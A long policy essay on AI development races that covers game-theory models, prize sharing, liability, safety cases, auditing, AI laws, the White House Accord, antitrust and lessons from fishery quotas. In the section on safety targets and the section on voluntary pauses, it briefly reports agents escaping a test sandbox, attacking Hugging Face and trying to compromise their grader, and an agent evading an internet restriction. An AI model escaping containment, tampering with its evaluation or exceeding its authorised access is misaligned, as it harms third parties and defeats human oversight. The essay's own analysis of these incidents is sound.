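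*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with penalties in a race much like the one Fernández Domingos and Han later tested on people. When unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the group does better with safe development if an unsafe player's risk of losing everything in a setback is above about 33%. But players who copy whoever is most successful end up developing safely only if that risk is above about 78%. Between those two levels, they develop unsafely even though they would all do better developing safely.

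In this middle range, slowing down unsafe players usually worked better than speeding up safe ones. Rewards were better only when they were costly to give but had a much larger effect. Below 33%, though, strong penalties stopped risk-taking that would have benefited the group, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the size of the risk is unknown, and penalties when it is clearly high.

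This argument for rewards is weaker when an accident could hurt the public. In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so speed can easily benefit the group. If outsiders bear most of the damage, speed benefits society in fewer cases, and penalising it by mistake does less harm. Players in the game also have to slow themselves down to reward one another, and safe players who don't reward others always do better than those who do. A government subsidy would avoid this free riding.

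### Sharing the prize

Suppose a rule makes each fast laboratory return the $2.5 billion it takes from its rivals, and the added accident risk is 0.5 percentage points, as in the original example. The laboratory keeps only $0.5 billion. Its own expected loss from the added risk is $0.25 billion, so it still gains $0.25 billion by moving fast.

If courts can also collect up to $200 billion after an accident, the laboratory's expected liability is $1 billion. This exceeds its $0.5 billion gain, so all three laboratories slow down. Without a shared prize, the same liability could not make them all do so.

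Sharing makes liability more effective because a smaller payment is enough to outweigh the gain. With full sharing, courts would need to be able to collect only $100 billion, instead of $600 billion, from a laboratory to cancel its gain. Partial sharing can also be enough. With an expected liability of $1 billion, a laboratory would slow down if it had to return more than 80% of what it took.

In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the industry's value also greatly lowers the chance of catastrophe, to 49%. Halving the effect of a lead on who wins lowers it to the same level.

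A rule that made companies return income from customers they had won would be a bad idea, because customers would lose much of the benefit of competition and the companies would have a good excuse to behave like a cartel. Practical proposals therefore try to share only exceptional profits.

### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a more extreme account of why the prize matters. In its scenario, two developers compete to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the system is safe, the winner takes all or most of its value. If it isn't, both suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it.

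Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers could each deploy an AI system with an 80% chance of being safe. Deployment costs $20 billion, and a safe system is worth $50 billion to the developer that deploys first. An unsafe system would cause a catastrophe costing each developer $200 billion, an expected loss of $40 billion each. The developer that deploys first expects 0.8 × 50 − 40 − 20, or −$20 billion. Its rival expects −$40 billion because it bears the same risk and wins nothing. Each would rather go first than second, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

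The $40 billion is the same whether a developer goes first or second, so it doesn't affect that choice. A developer rushes to deploy once the system's value passes $25 billion, but the winner breaks even only at $75 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a catastrophe cost each developer $400 billion instead, they would still rush at $25 billion, but the winner would break even only at $125 billion. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the region larger without making developers more cautious.

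Let *I* be the cost of deployment, π the chance that the system is safe, *P* an extra payment that only the winner must make if it is unsafe, and *S* the loser's share of a safe system's value. Developers rush once the value exceeds [*I* + (1 − π)*P*] / [π(1 − 2*S*)]. With the same figures, the remedies have the following effects:

| Remedy | Value at which developers rush to deploy |
|---|---|
| None | $25 billion |
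| Liability of $200 billion | $75 billion |
| Liability of $400 billion | $125 billion |
| Loser gets 20% | $42 billion |
| Loser gets 40% | $125 billion |
| Liability of $200 billion, and loser gets 20% | $125 billion |

Tan aims for $125 billion, the value at which the two developers together break even. Liability alone reaches this target if it is twice the damage that a catastrophe does to each developer, because there are two of them. Sharing alone reaches it if the loser gets 40% of the prize, and a smaller share has surprisingly little effect. Combining half of that liability with half of that share also works.

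Since nobody could collect damages after global ruin, Tan suggests that developers put money into escrow or a catastrophe bond before deployment. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This amounts to a fine for skipping certification, so its effectiveness depends on the certifier's reliability. Tan also accepts that no developer could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that a developer expecting total dominance might willingly give up a smaller deposit.

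Tan's conclusion that greater danger doesn't slow a race seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model firms are more willing to pace themselves when the hazard is higher. The results differ because Tan's developers expect a rival to deploy anyway, so waiting doesn't protect them, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can both keep waiting, so restraint can prevent the disaster. Tan's model therefore describes the last stage of a race between developers who have given up on cooperation better than it describes the whole race.

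Some developers also race because they think their own system would be safer. In the invented example, a developer that thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70% sees $20 billion of extra value in going first. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would rush to deploy even a system that earned nothing. Sharing profits does little to weaken this motive, but credible evidence that the rival is careful might do more.

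### Windfall clauses and public ownership

Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company that signs one promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large, so the winner and its shareholders pay. Signing should be easiest early, while every company thinks it might lose and the promise costs nothing yet.

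But O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money to benefit the public, whereas in Tan's calculation it goes to the losing developer. In the invented example, giving 40% to the loser raises the value at which developers rush from $25 billion to $125 billion. Giving 40% to the public raises it only to $42 billion, because the loser still gets nothing. The winner would have to give the public 80% to raise it to $125 billion.

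A clause that covers only extreme profits also lets companies keep competing for ordinary ones, and a winner powerful enough to dominate its rivals might refuse to pay. If sharing is too generous, companies may delay useful systems as well as dangerous ones. Tan considers this acceptable because lost benefits are finite and recoverable, but the loss is permanent for people who die waiting for a new medicine.

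Public ownership is another way to share profits. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies. Taking the same fraction of every company wouldn't by itself slow any of them, because the remaining shareholders would still profit when their company beat a rival. A fund with large stakes in all the competitors would have less reason to want a race, since its gains in one company would be partly offset by losses in another. But it would have to use its votes to influence the companies, and doing so might also reduce healthy competition.

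### A voluntary scheme that pays for itself

Most of these remedies need a government or a treaty. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on Tan's model to propose a remedy that needs neither. An independent matchmaker would help laboratories share computing power, data and research, charge them a fee for each deal, and spend the money on safety research.

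Suppose a deal would be worth $20 billion to two laboratories together, but they would have to spend $25 billion on negotiation, legal work and checking to arrange it themselves. If the matchmaker can arrange it for a fee of $8 billion, each laboratory gains $6 billion. The fee should equal the expected harm from the extra speed the deal creates. Laboratories that avoid the fee would lose access to future deals.

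Kapelko proves that the scheme eventually makes AI safe enough to close the suicide region, under assumptions that include the loser keeping some of the prize. In the invented example, if the loser keeps 10%, the region closes only when the chance of catastrophe falls to 1.25%. If the loser gets nothing, which Tan considers close to the truth for AGI, the region stays open while any risk remains, so the scheme still depends on some form of prize sharing.

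It could also make the race worse. The deals speed up development by design, and some research labelled as safety work also improves capabilities. Kapelko finds that if too much of the money ends up advancing capabilities, safety can't catch up, however many deals are added. The matchmaker would therefore fund only projects that measure as weakly connected to general capabilities, but researchers disagree about how to judge some kinds of work, such as research into how models work internally.

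The laboratories would vote on the fee and would have an obvious reason to set it too low. If the correct fee were larger than the value of a deal, which is likely when a catastrophe would do great damage, they would not use the matchmaker. State projects could also ignore it. The scheme is worth considering as a way to fund safety research but is a poor substitute for rules that slow the race.

### Publishing capability findings

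Developers can also share knowledge instead of money. Gan considers a case in which every laboratory immediately publishes all its capability findings. The laboratories would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and they would no longer compete for the prize.

Publication would also stop each laboratory from ignoring most of the danger it creates. With three laboratories, extra research by one speeds everyone up by a third as much as the same increase by all three, and adds a third as much danger. Each laboratory therefore balances earlier arrival against danger as a common rule would, and the chance of catastrophe falls to the same level, about 6%.

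Under this policy, a laboratory that makes a discovery loses its advantage. A laboratory that published while its rivals kept their findings secret would only help them, so a government would probably have to require every laboratory to publish. Gan notes that delays and secret research would bring back part of the contest. At the baseline, a six-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a particular rival by about 1.6.

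Gan's calculation covers loss of control over AI but not deliberate misuse, which publication could make easier. In Gan's less dangerous case, the chance of catastrophe is 25% with racing and 3.8% under a common rule. If publication really does slow everyone down, it would still reduce the total risk in this case unless misuse added an independent chance of catastrophe above about 22%, which is a high threshold.

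Foreign rivals make that unlikely. A foreign developer could read the published findings, keep its own secret and continue at full speed. If Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, publication could close much of that gap just as American laboratories slowed down. The race would then continue, with an added risk of misuse. Gan's model does not include foreign rivals. Sharing findings only with domestic laboratories would require keeping them from leaking abroad.

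Full publication is therefore a promising remedy only if all leading developers, including foreign ones, take part and the findings don't make mass harm much easier. Publishing only safety findings carries less risk of misuse, but developers would still compete for the prize.

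## Setting safety requirements that bind every developer

In the three-laboratory example, a laboratory that moves slowly while both rivals move fast is $3 billion worse off than if all three had moved slowly. A rule that requires all three to move slowly removes this penalty for being careful, because no laboratory loses customers to a faster rival.

A promise by one laboratory to move slowly achieves much less. If it alone does so, total expected damage falls only from $15 billion to $10 billion. The laboratory gives up $2.75 billion, and almost all of the benefit goes to other people.

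### One laboratory's restraint against a common rule

Gan compares the two for three laboratories that each initially spend 50% of their compute on capability research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In each row below, one laboratory commits to a lower share and its rivals respond in their own interest. The last column gives the result if all three adopt the lower share.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one laboratory restrained | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
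|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In all three cases, one laboratory acting alone achieves less than a third of the reduction that the common rule would.

The laboratory that cuts its share to 0.06% takes 69 months to finish the takeoff period, while its rivals take about 20. Under Gan's formula for the prize, the laboratory's chance of winning falls from 33% to about 1%. The rivals slow down somewhat because each now has only one serious competitor and a roughly even chance of winning, so another month's lead is worth a little less. The reduction in hazard that would persuade them to accept a month's delay falls only from 8.25% to about 7.5%.

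Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57% would still greatly benefit the public if the model were right. But the restrained laboratory's expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even after counting its better chance of surviving, so a board that cared only about profit would refuse restraint.

### Requiring safety work without limiting speed

A common rule can require more safety work while leaving each developer free to choose its speed. Such a rule is easier to agree on than one that also limits capability research, but Gan's model suggests that it achieves less. In the model, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Limiting capability research as well lowers it to 4.1%.

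Two assumptions explain most of the disappointing result. The first is that safety research has diminishing returns, so five times as much compute makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. The second is that laboratories respond to the lower danger by racing harder, so they raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute.

At that point they have no compute left to serve customers. Real laboratories need the revenue, which Gan leaves out of their payoff, so they would probably speed up less than this. A smaller safety share of 10% leaves some compute for customers, but reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 67.5%.

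### Technical rule, performance target or safety case

A safety requirement can be a technical rule, which prescribes a precaution such as keeping test agents off the internet. An inspector can check compliance quickly, and a new company knows exactly what to do. But regulators have to know which precautions work, and in AI most of that knowledge is inside the industry. A developer can also follow every rule and still be dangerous in a way that no rule covers.

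A performance target prescribes a result and lets the developer choose how to reach it. Dario Amodei has proposed a similar approach for the whole industry. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, a model that reached a specified capability, such as breaking into software on its own at a certain success rate, would have to pass specified alignment tests before the developer could train it further or release it.

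Safety targets depend on trustworthy tests, but developers can train a model to pass a known test without making it safer, and the model itself may interfere with the test. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment of a hacking test. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer must identify the dangers and persuade a reviewer that it has dealt with them. This suits a technology that regulators don't fully understand. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s. The AI Futures Project proposes a version for AI in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group judges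 that this would cut the chance of catastrophe in its example from 75% to about 40%, though it has no data from such a scheme.

A safety case can become a paperwork exercise that supports a conclusion already reached. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently produced a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the case was riddled with errors, and that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. An AI developer with a release date to meet would be under similar pressure to conclude that its system was safe, and it would have no comparable operating record to examine.

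These approaches work better together. A few technical rules can cover precautions that everyone agrees on, while a safety case covers dangers specific to the model. A reviewer who is paid to look for flaws in the case and can run new tests makes it harder for a developer to pass with empty paperwork.

### Who audits, and who pays the auditor

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who finds serious problems may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

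Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the plants reduced their pollution.

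The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the payment alone. It is still good evidence that auditors can produce very different audits depending on who hires them and who checks their work. For AI, a government could charge developers a levy and assign auditors itself.

Auditors' work would be harder to check for AI models than for chimney emissions, which anyone with the right instrument can measure again. Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is safe. Few people have the skills to audit one, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Public funding would not remove the sympathy for developers that these ties create, but a ban on moving straight from auditing a developer to working for it might help.

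### What triggers the duty

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which models a law covers, because a developer knows the figure before it finishes training. A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that required 10²⁶ FLOP would require only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and a law that applied only above 10²⁶ would not cover it.

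A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, it will cover more models that are far behind the frontier and that regulators already understand well, so someone has to revise it regularly. The European Commission can change the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new act of parliament, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the state's legislature.

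When the duty begins matters as much as the number. Newsday describes an executive order from June 2026 that lets the federal government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release, if the developer agrees. Even compulsory vetting at that stage could come too late, because about 95% of the agents that escaped in July were running an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. A requirement meant to prevent such accidents has to apply before a developer tests or uses a powerful model internally.

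### What happens when a developer fails

A developer can choose to break a rule and pay the fine, so the size of the fine matters. The largest percentage fine under the EU's rules for these models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In the invented example, a laboratory gains $3 billion by moving fast. Even if it were certain to be caught, a 3% fine would cancel that gain only if its turnover were at least $100 billion.

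If authorities can block a release or stop training, developers can't pay instead of complying, but the authorities' own mistakes then do more harm. If they need six months to read a safety case, every developer waits six months, including the careful ones. Severe penalties can also discourage staff from reporting problems. A sensible compromise would be to punish a concealed accident much more heavily than one reported promptly, and to leave compensation for the damage to liability law.

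### The advantage to established firms

A requirement with a fixed cost burdens a small company more than a large one. If an audit and the staff to support it cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion pays 0.1% of its revenue, while one with revenue of $100 million pays 20%.

Competitors and officials suspect that this is partly why the requirement appeals to large laboratories. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in the Indian Express, quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, describing Amodei's proposals as the latest attempt by established Silicon Valley firms to shape regulation in their own interest. Some supporters may have this motive, but that doesn't determine whether the requirement would make AI safer.

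Exempting small companies reduces their burden but leaves a gap, because a small company could train or modify a dangerous model. Publicly funding small developers' audits instead would avoid this gap. In Gan's model, laboratories race much less when there are two of them than when there are three. If that is right, a barrier to entry could lower the risk, although competition officials would dislike it and customers would have fewer companies to choose from for as long as it lasted.

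### The laws and the White House Accord

None of the following regimes directly limits how fast a developer may advance.

| Regime | Who it covers | Outside audit | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of models presumed to pose such risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | Not in the Act, but the code of practice generally calls for outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |
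| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties on those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly large developers, defined much as in California | None required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California's SB 813, in its 2025 version | Developers that choose to seek certification | Yes, by private bodies that the state approves | Loss of certification |
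| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Yes, by an auditor the company works with | None |

The EU's requirements are the strictest of these. Providers have to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

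A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it promise to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. In principle this could slow a developer down, although each one proposes its own criteria for what is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, but they have to show another way that they comply.

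SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety plan enforceable, but the developer can weaken the plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The developer also has to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, like California's, requires published plans and incident reports, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting most incidents.

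The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have rewarded developers for accepting inspection. Private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have certified developers, who could then have used the certification to help defend themselves against some lawsuits. If those bodies competed for clients, they would have the same motive to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat, and lenient certification would also weaken developers' liability.

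Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promises to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing.

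The auditor's task is also narrow. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, auditors will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as designed.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary critical of the laboratories, argues that the signatories already had all four layers and that writing the same structure into law would burden only their smaller rivals. If the signatories did already have all four, the Accord has changed very little so far. A law would burden smaller rivals only if it covered them, and the thresholds in SB 53 already exempt most of them.

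### Why the Accord would not slow the race

Gan argues that the Accord leaves each laboratory's reason to hurry unchanged. A laboratory can still choose how much compute to spend on capability research, and a month's lead is worth as much as before. In the model, the three laboratories therefore still spend 50% of their compute on this research. If the audits led them to do more safety work, the danger would fall, but only within the limits that the 25% safety share illustrates.

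This conclusion depends much less on Gan's invented numbers than the percentages do. It follows because nothing in the Accord penalizes speed or makes being first less valuable. Auditors could change that if they had the power to halt a training run until the developer fixed a problem, since a reckless laboratory would lose time, but the Accord doesn't give them that power.

The signatories also say they will meet regularly to set standards, and that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law. Meetings could help a little if they reassured each company about its rivals, because Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities. But the companies don't have to publish their audit results. A law that repeated the four steps would make the audits compulsory but still let each company choose its own speed.

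### What developers did voluntarily in 2026

OpenAI's main pauses followed failures of its own systems. Axios reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. By 3 September, according to AFP, OpenAI had begun releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

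Another pause came later that month. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

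Anthropic described similar steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses probably cost the companies money, so they are better evidence of concern than a speech. But each company was responding to a problem it had found in its own systems, one that could have exposed it to lawsuits and lost customers. A company might pause for those reasons even if it gave no weight to harm it would never have to pay for. Each company also decided for itself, with no outside judge, when it was safe to resume.

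Anthropic had once promised to go further and pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In Gan's model, a laboratory that stops alone gives up nearly all its chance of the prize while its rivals slow only a little, which is why a company might make this change. But stopping alone still lowers the chance of catastrophe in the model by 18 percentage points, a benefit everyone else loses if the company doesn't pause.

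On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments eventually extend the limits worldwide. The limits could cover training compute, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, the one step that needs no cooperation from rivals.

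Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, and ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. None of these replies committed a company to a particular speed.

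### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Even developers that want to commit to a speed might break the law by doing so together. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including those that fix prices or simply restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

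Holland & Knight warns that a court could regard a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. If restricting output were the agreement's only purpose, its safety benefits would probably not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger.

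Joint safety research carries much less antitrust risk if each company still sets its own timetable. Companies can also share technical warnings. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement by the federal competition authorities that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems. The statement covers information such as the signs of an attack, but doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

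One can reasonably argue that a limit on research differs from an ordinary cartel. Gan points out that it would free compute to serve customers, so companies wouldn't have to sell less of what they already offer. But customers would wait longer for better models, and courts also protect competition to innovate.

The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements between companies. A developer may therefore slow down on its own and hope its rivals follow, which is all that pacing requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But developers may need to talk before they can trust each other, and what they say can become evidence of an agreement.

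In an antitrust suit, AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of publicly agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. The users would have to show that the executives' statements amounted to an agreement, and separate expressions of support for an idea are fairly weak evidence of one.

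### Exemptions, guidance and legislation

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, sees no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. He is probably right about discussions, but his point does not extend to an agreement to limit the speed of development.

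Officials have been sceptical of exempting AI companies from competition law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and such an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for work on safety and has offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern.

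Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. Many would welcome official guidance or a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Companies have had little general guidance since December 2024, when the authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the authorities asked in early 2026 for comments on a replacement but had not issued one when the commentary appeared.

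Guidance would help with shared tests and warnings, but it would protect an agreement on speed only weakly. Federal authorities can use it to explain what they intend to do, but customers and state governments can still sue. Under American law, private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits this to actual losses for research ventures and standards bodies that register, and guarantees that courts will judge them under the rule of reason. Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial for an agreement on speed.

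A statutory exemption could stop the lawsuits, but it would let the companies choose the limit. They might choose one that suited their profits, as in Gan's model, where the common rule ignores harm to outsiders. They could also use the same meetings to divide up customers.

A legislature can avoid most of these problems by setting the limit itself. Developers that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other, and American companies can legally lobby together for legislation that restricts competition. The limit would still need enforcement, because a developer that secretly exceeded it would gain the same lead over its rivals as before.

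## What fisheries, ozone and climate agreements show

Governments have decades of experience with limits that each person or country would like to exceed. Some of these limits have worked well, and others have changed very little. Fisheries are a useful first case because a badly designed fishing limit creates a race much like the one between AI developers.

### How a catch limit can start a race

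Suppose ten identical boats share a fishery and the government closes the season once they have landed a total of 1,000 tonnes. Each boat catches 10 tonnes a day, so the season lasts ten days and each boat lands 100 tonnes. One owner then buys an engine that doubles his boat's daily catch. The season now lasts about nine days, and his boat lands 182 tonnes while each of the others lands 91. If the other owners buy the same engine, the season shrinks to five days and every boat lands 100 tonnes again, but all ten owners have paid for an engine.

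A limit on the total catch protects the fish, as long as officials can close the season in time. But fishers still race each other, because a fish belongs to whoever catches it first. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith point out in *Slowing the race to fish* that limiting only the total catch can make the race worse.

A catch share is a right to land a fixed fraction of the total allowed catch. If the limit is 1,000 tonnes a year, an owner with a 10% share can land his 100 tonnes on whichever days suit him, and a faster engine doesn't entitle him to more fish. If owners can trade their shares, those with high costs can sell to those with low costs, and both gain. Shares also give owners an interest in the stock's future. If the fish recover and the government raises the limit to 1,500 tonnes, the same 10% share allows 150 tonnes a year.

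That interest is only partial, because an owner with a 10% share who secretly lands 10 tonnes too many keeps all the money but bears only about a tenth of the damage to future catches. Shares remove the reason to hurry, but somebody still has to check what each boat lands.

### Alaska halibut before and after quotas

Before 1995, Alaska's halibut fishery had a limit on the total catch but no individual shares, and the season shrank to a few days a year. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that boats landed about 27 million pounds in one 24-hour opening that June, 60% of the year's limit for the Gulf of Alaska. These openings went ahead whatever the weather. Arne Fuglvog, a fisherman interviewed for PBS's *Management, Overfishing, & Alaskan Halibut*, recalled that crews set as much gear as they could and often failed to retrieve it all, so the lost hooks kept killing fish.

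In 1995 the government gave recent halibut fishers individual quotas based on their past landings. The official season has since lasted about eight months, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024).

The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016) gives the most detailed account of what followed. It uses the average of 1992 to 1994 as its baseline, except for lost gear, for which it uses the ten years before quotas.

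| | Before quotas | After quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which boats fished, as a share of the longest season allowed | 1% | 68–81% |
| Landings against the limit | 48.2 million pounds against a limit of 47.1 million | Never above the limit |
| Halibut killed by lost gear | 0.77–3.27 million pounds a year | 0.04–0.28 million pounds a year |
| Share of halibut sold fresh | 20% | 48% |

The review has no comparison group, but the number of fishing days jumped in the first year of quotas, and it is hard to think of a cause other than the quotas. The evidence that they made fishing safer is weaker. Hazards seem to have declined slightly, and 15 people still died fishing for halibut and sablefish (which came under the same programme) between 2001 and 2015.

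The halibut quota programme made it much easier to keep to a catch limit, but the size of the stock still depended on nature and on officials choosing the right limit. The limit fell from 59 million pounds in 2003 to 16 million in 2014, and biologists found no direct link between the programme and the size of the stock.

### Evidence from other fisheries

Alaska had one of the most extreme races, so other fisheries had less to gain. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017), Birkenbach and colleagues matched each of 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that did not adopt them at that time, and compared how the timing of the catch changed. Fishermen with catch shares took about a month longer, on average, to land 80% of the year's catch, according to Birkenbach's summary, *New evidence that catch shares slow the “race to fish”*.

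The season became shorter in a few of the 39 fisheries, mostly those for cheaper species in places where crews hold quotas for several kinds of fish. In New England, for example, the cod season lengthened while the haddock season shortened, according to Birkenbach's dissertation, *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018). Crews may catch a cheap species quickly so that they have time to fish carefully for a valuable one.

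A slower fishing season does not guarantee a healthy stock. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) used catch records from 1950 to 2003 to compare collapse rates in 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted tradable quotas by 2003. A fishery counted as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed, and the rate among those with quotas was about half the rate among those without.

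This comparison might be misleading, because governments may have introduced quotas mainly in fisheries that were already in good condition. Most early adopters were in well-governed places such as Iceland, New Zealand, Australia and Alaska. Costello and colleagues therefore compared quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or with related species, and also compared each fishery with itself over time. In the matched comparisons, the collapse rate was about 7 percentage points lower in quota fisheries, however long they had had quotas. That gap could partly reflect which fisheries were given quotas. But it also grew by 0.4 to 0.5 points with each year under quotas. Collapse rates elsewhere were rising by about 0.5 points a year, so quotas roughly stopped that rise.

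These methods account for permanent differences between fisheries better than for reforms introduced together. A government that introduces quotas often sets a stricter limit and inspects landings more carefully at the same time, and either could explain some of the improvement. Catches are also an imperfect measure of how many fish are left, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge. The study is reasonably good evidence that the whole package helps, but weaker evidence that the tradable shares caused most of the improvement.

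### Fewer owners, discarded fish and the high seas

Trading quotas tends to concentrate a fishery in fewer hands. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski found in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota* that the number of active halibut boats fell by 73% between 1995 and 2014, and the number of quota holders by 44%. This happened even though the rules limit how much quota one person can own and how much one boat can land. Some of the decline was intended, because there had been too many boats. But the first owners received their quotas free, while young people who want to start fishing have to buy theirs, and some small coastal communities lost access to the fishery.

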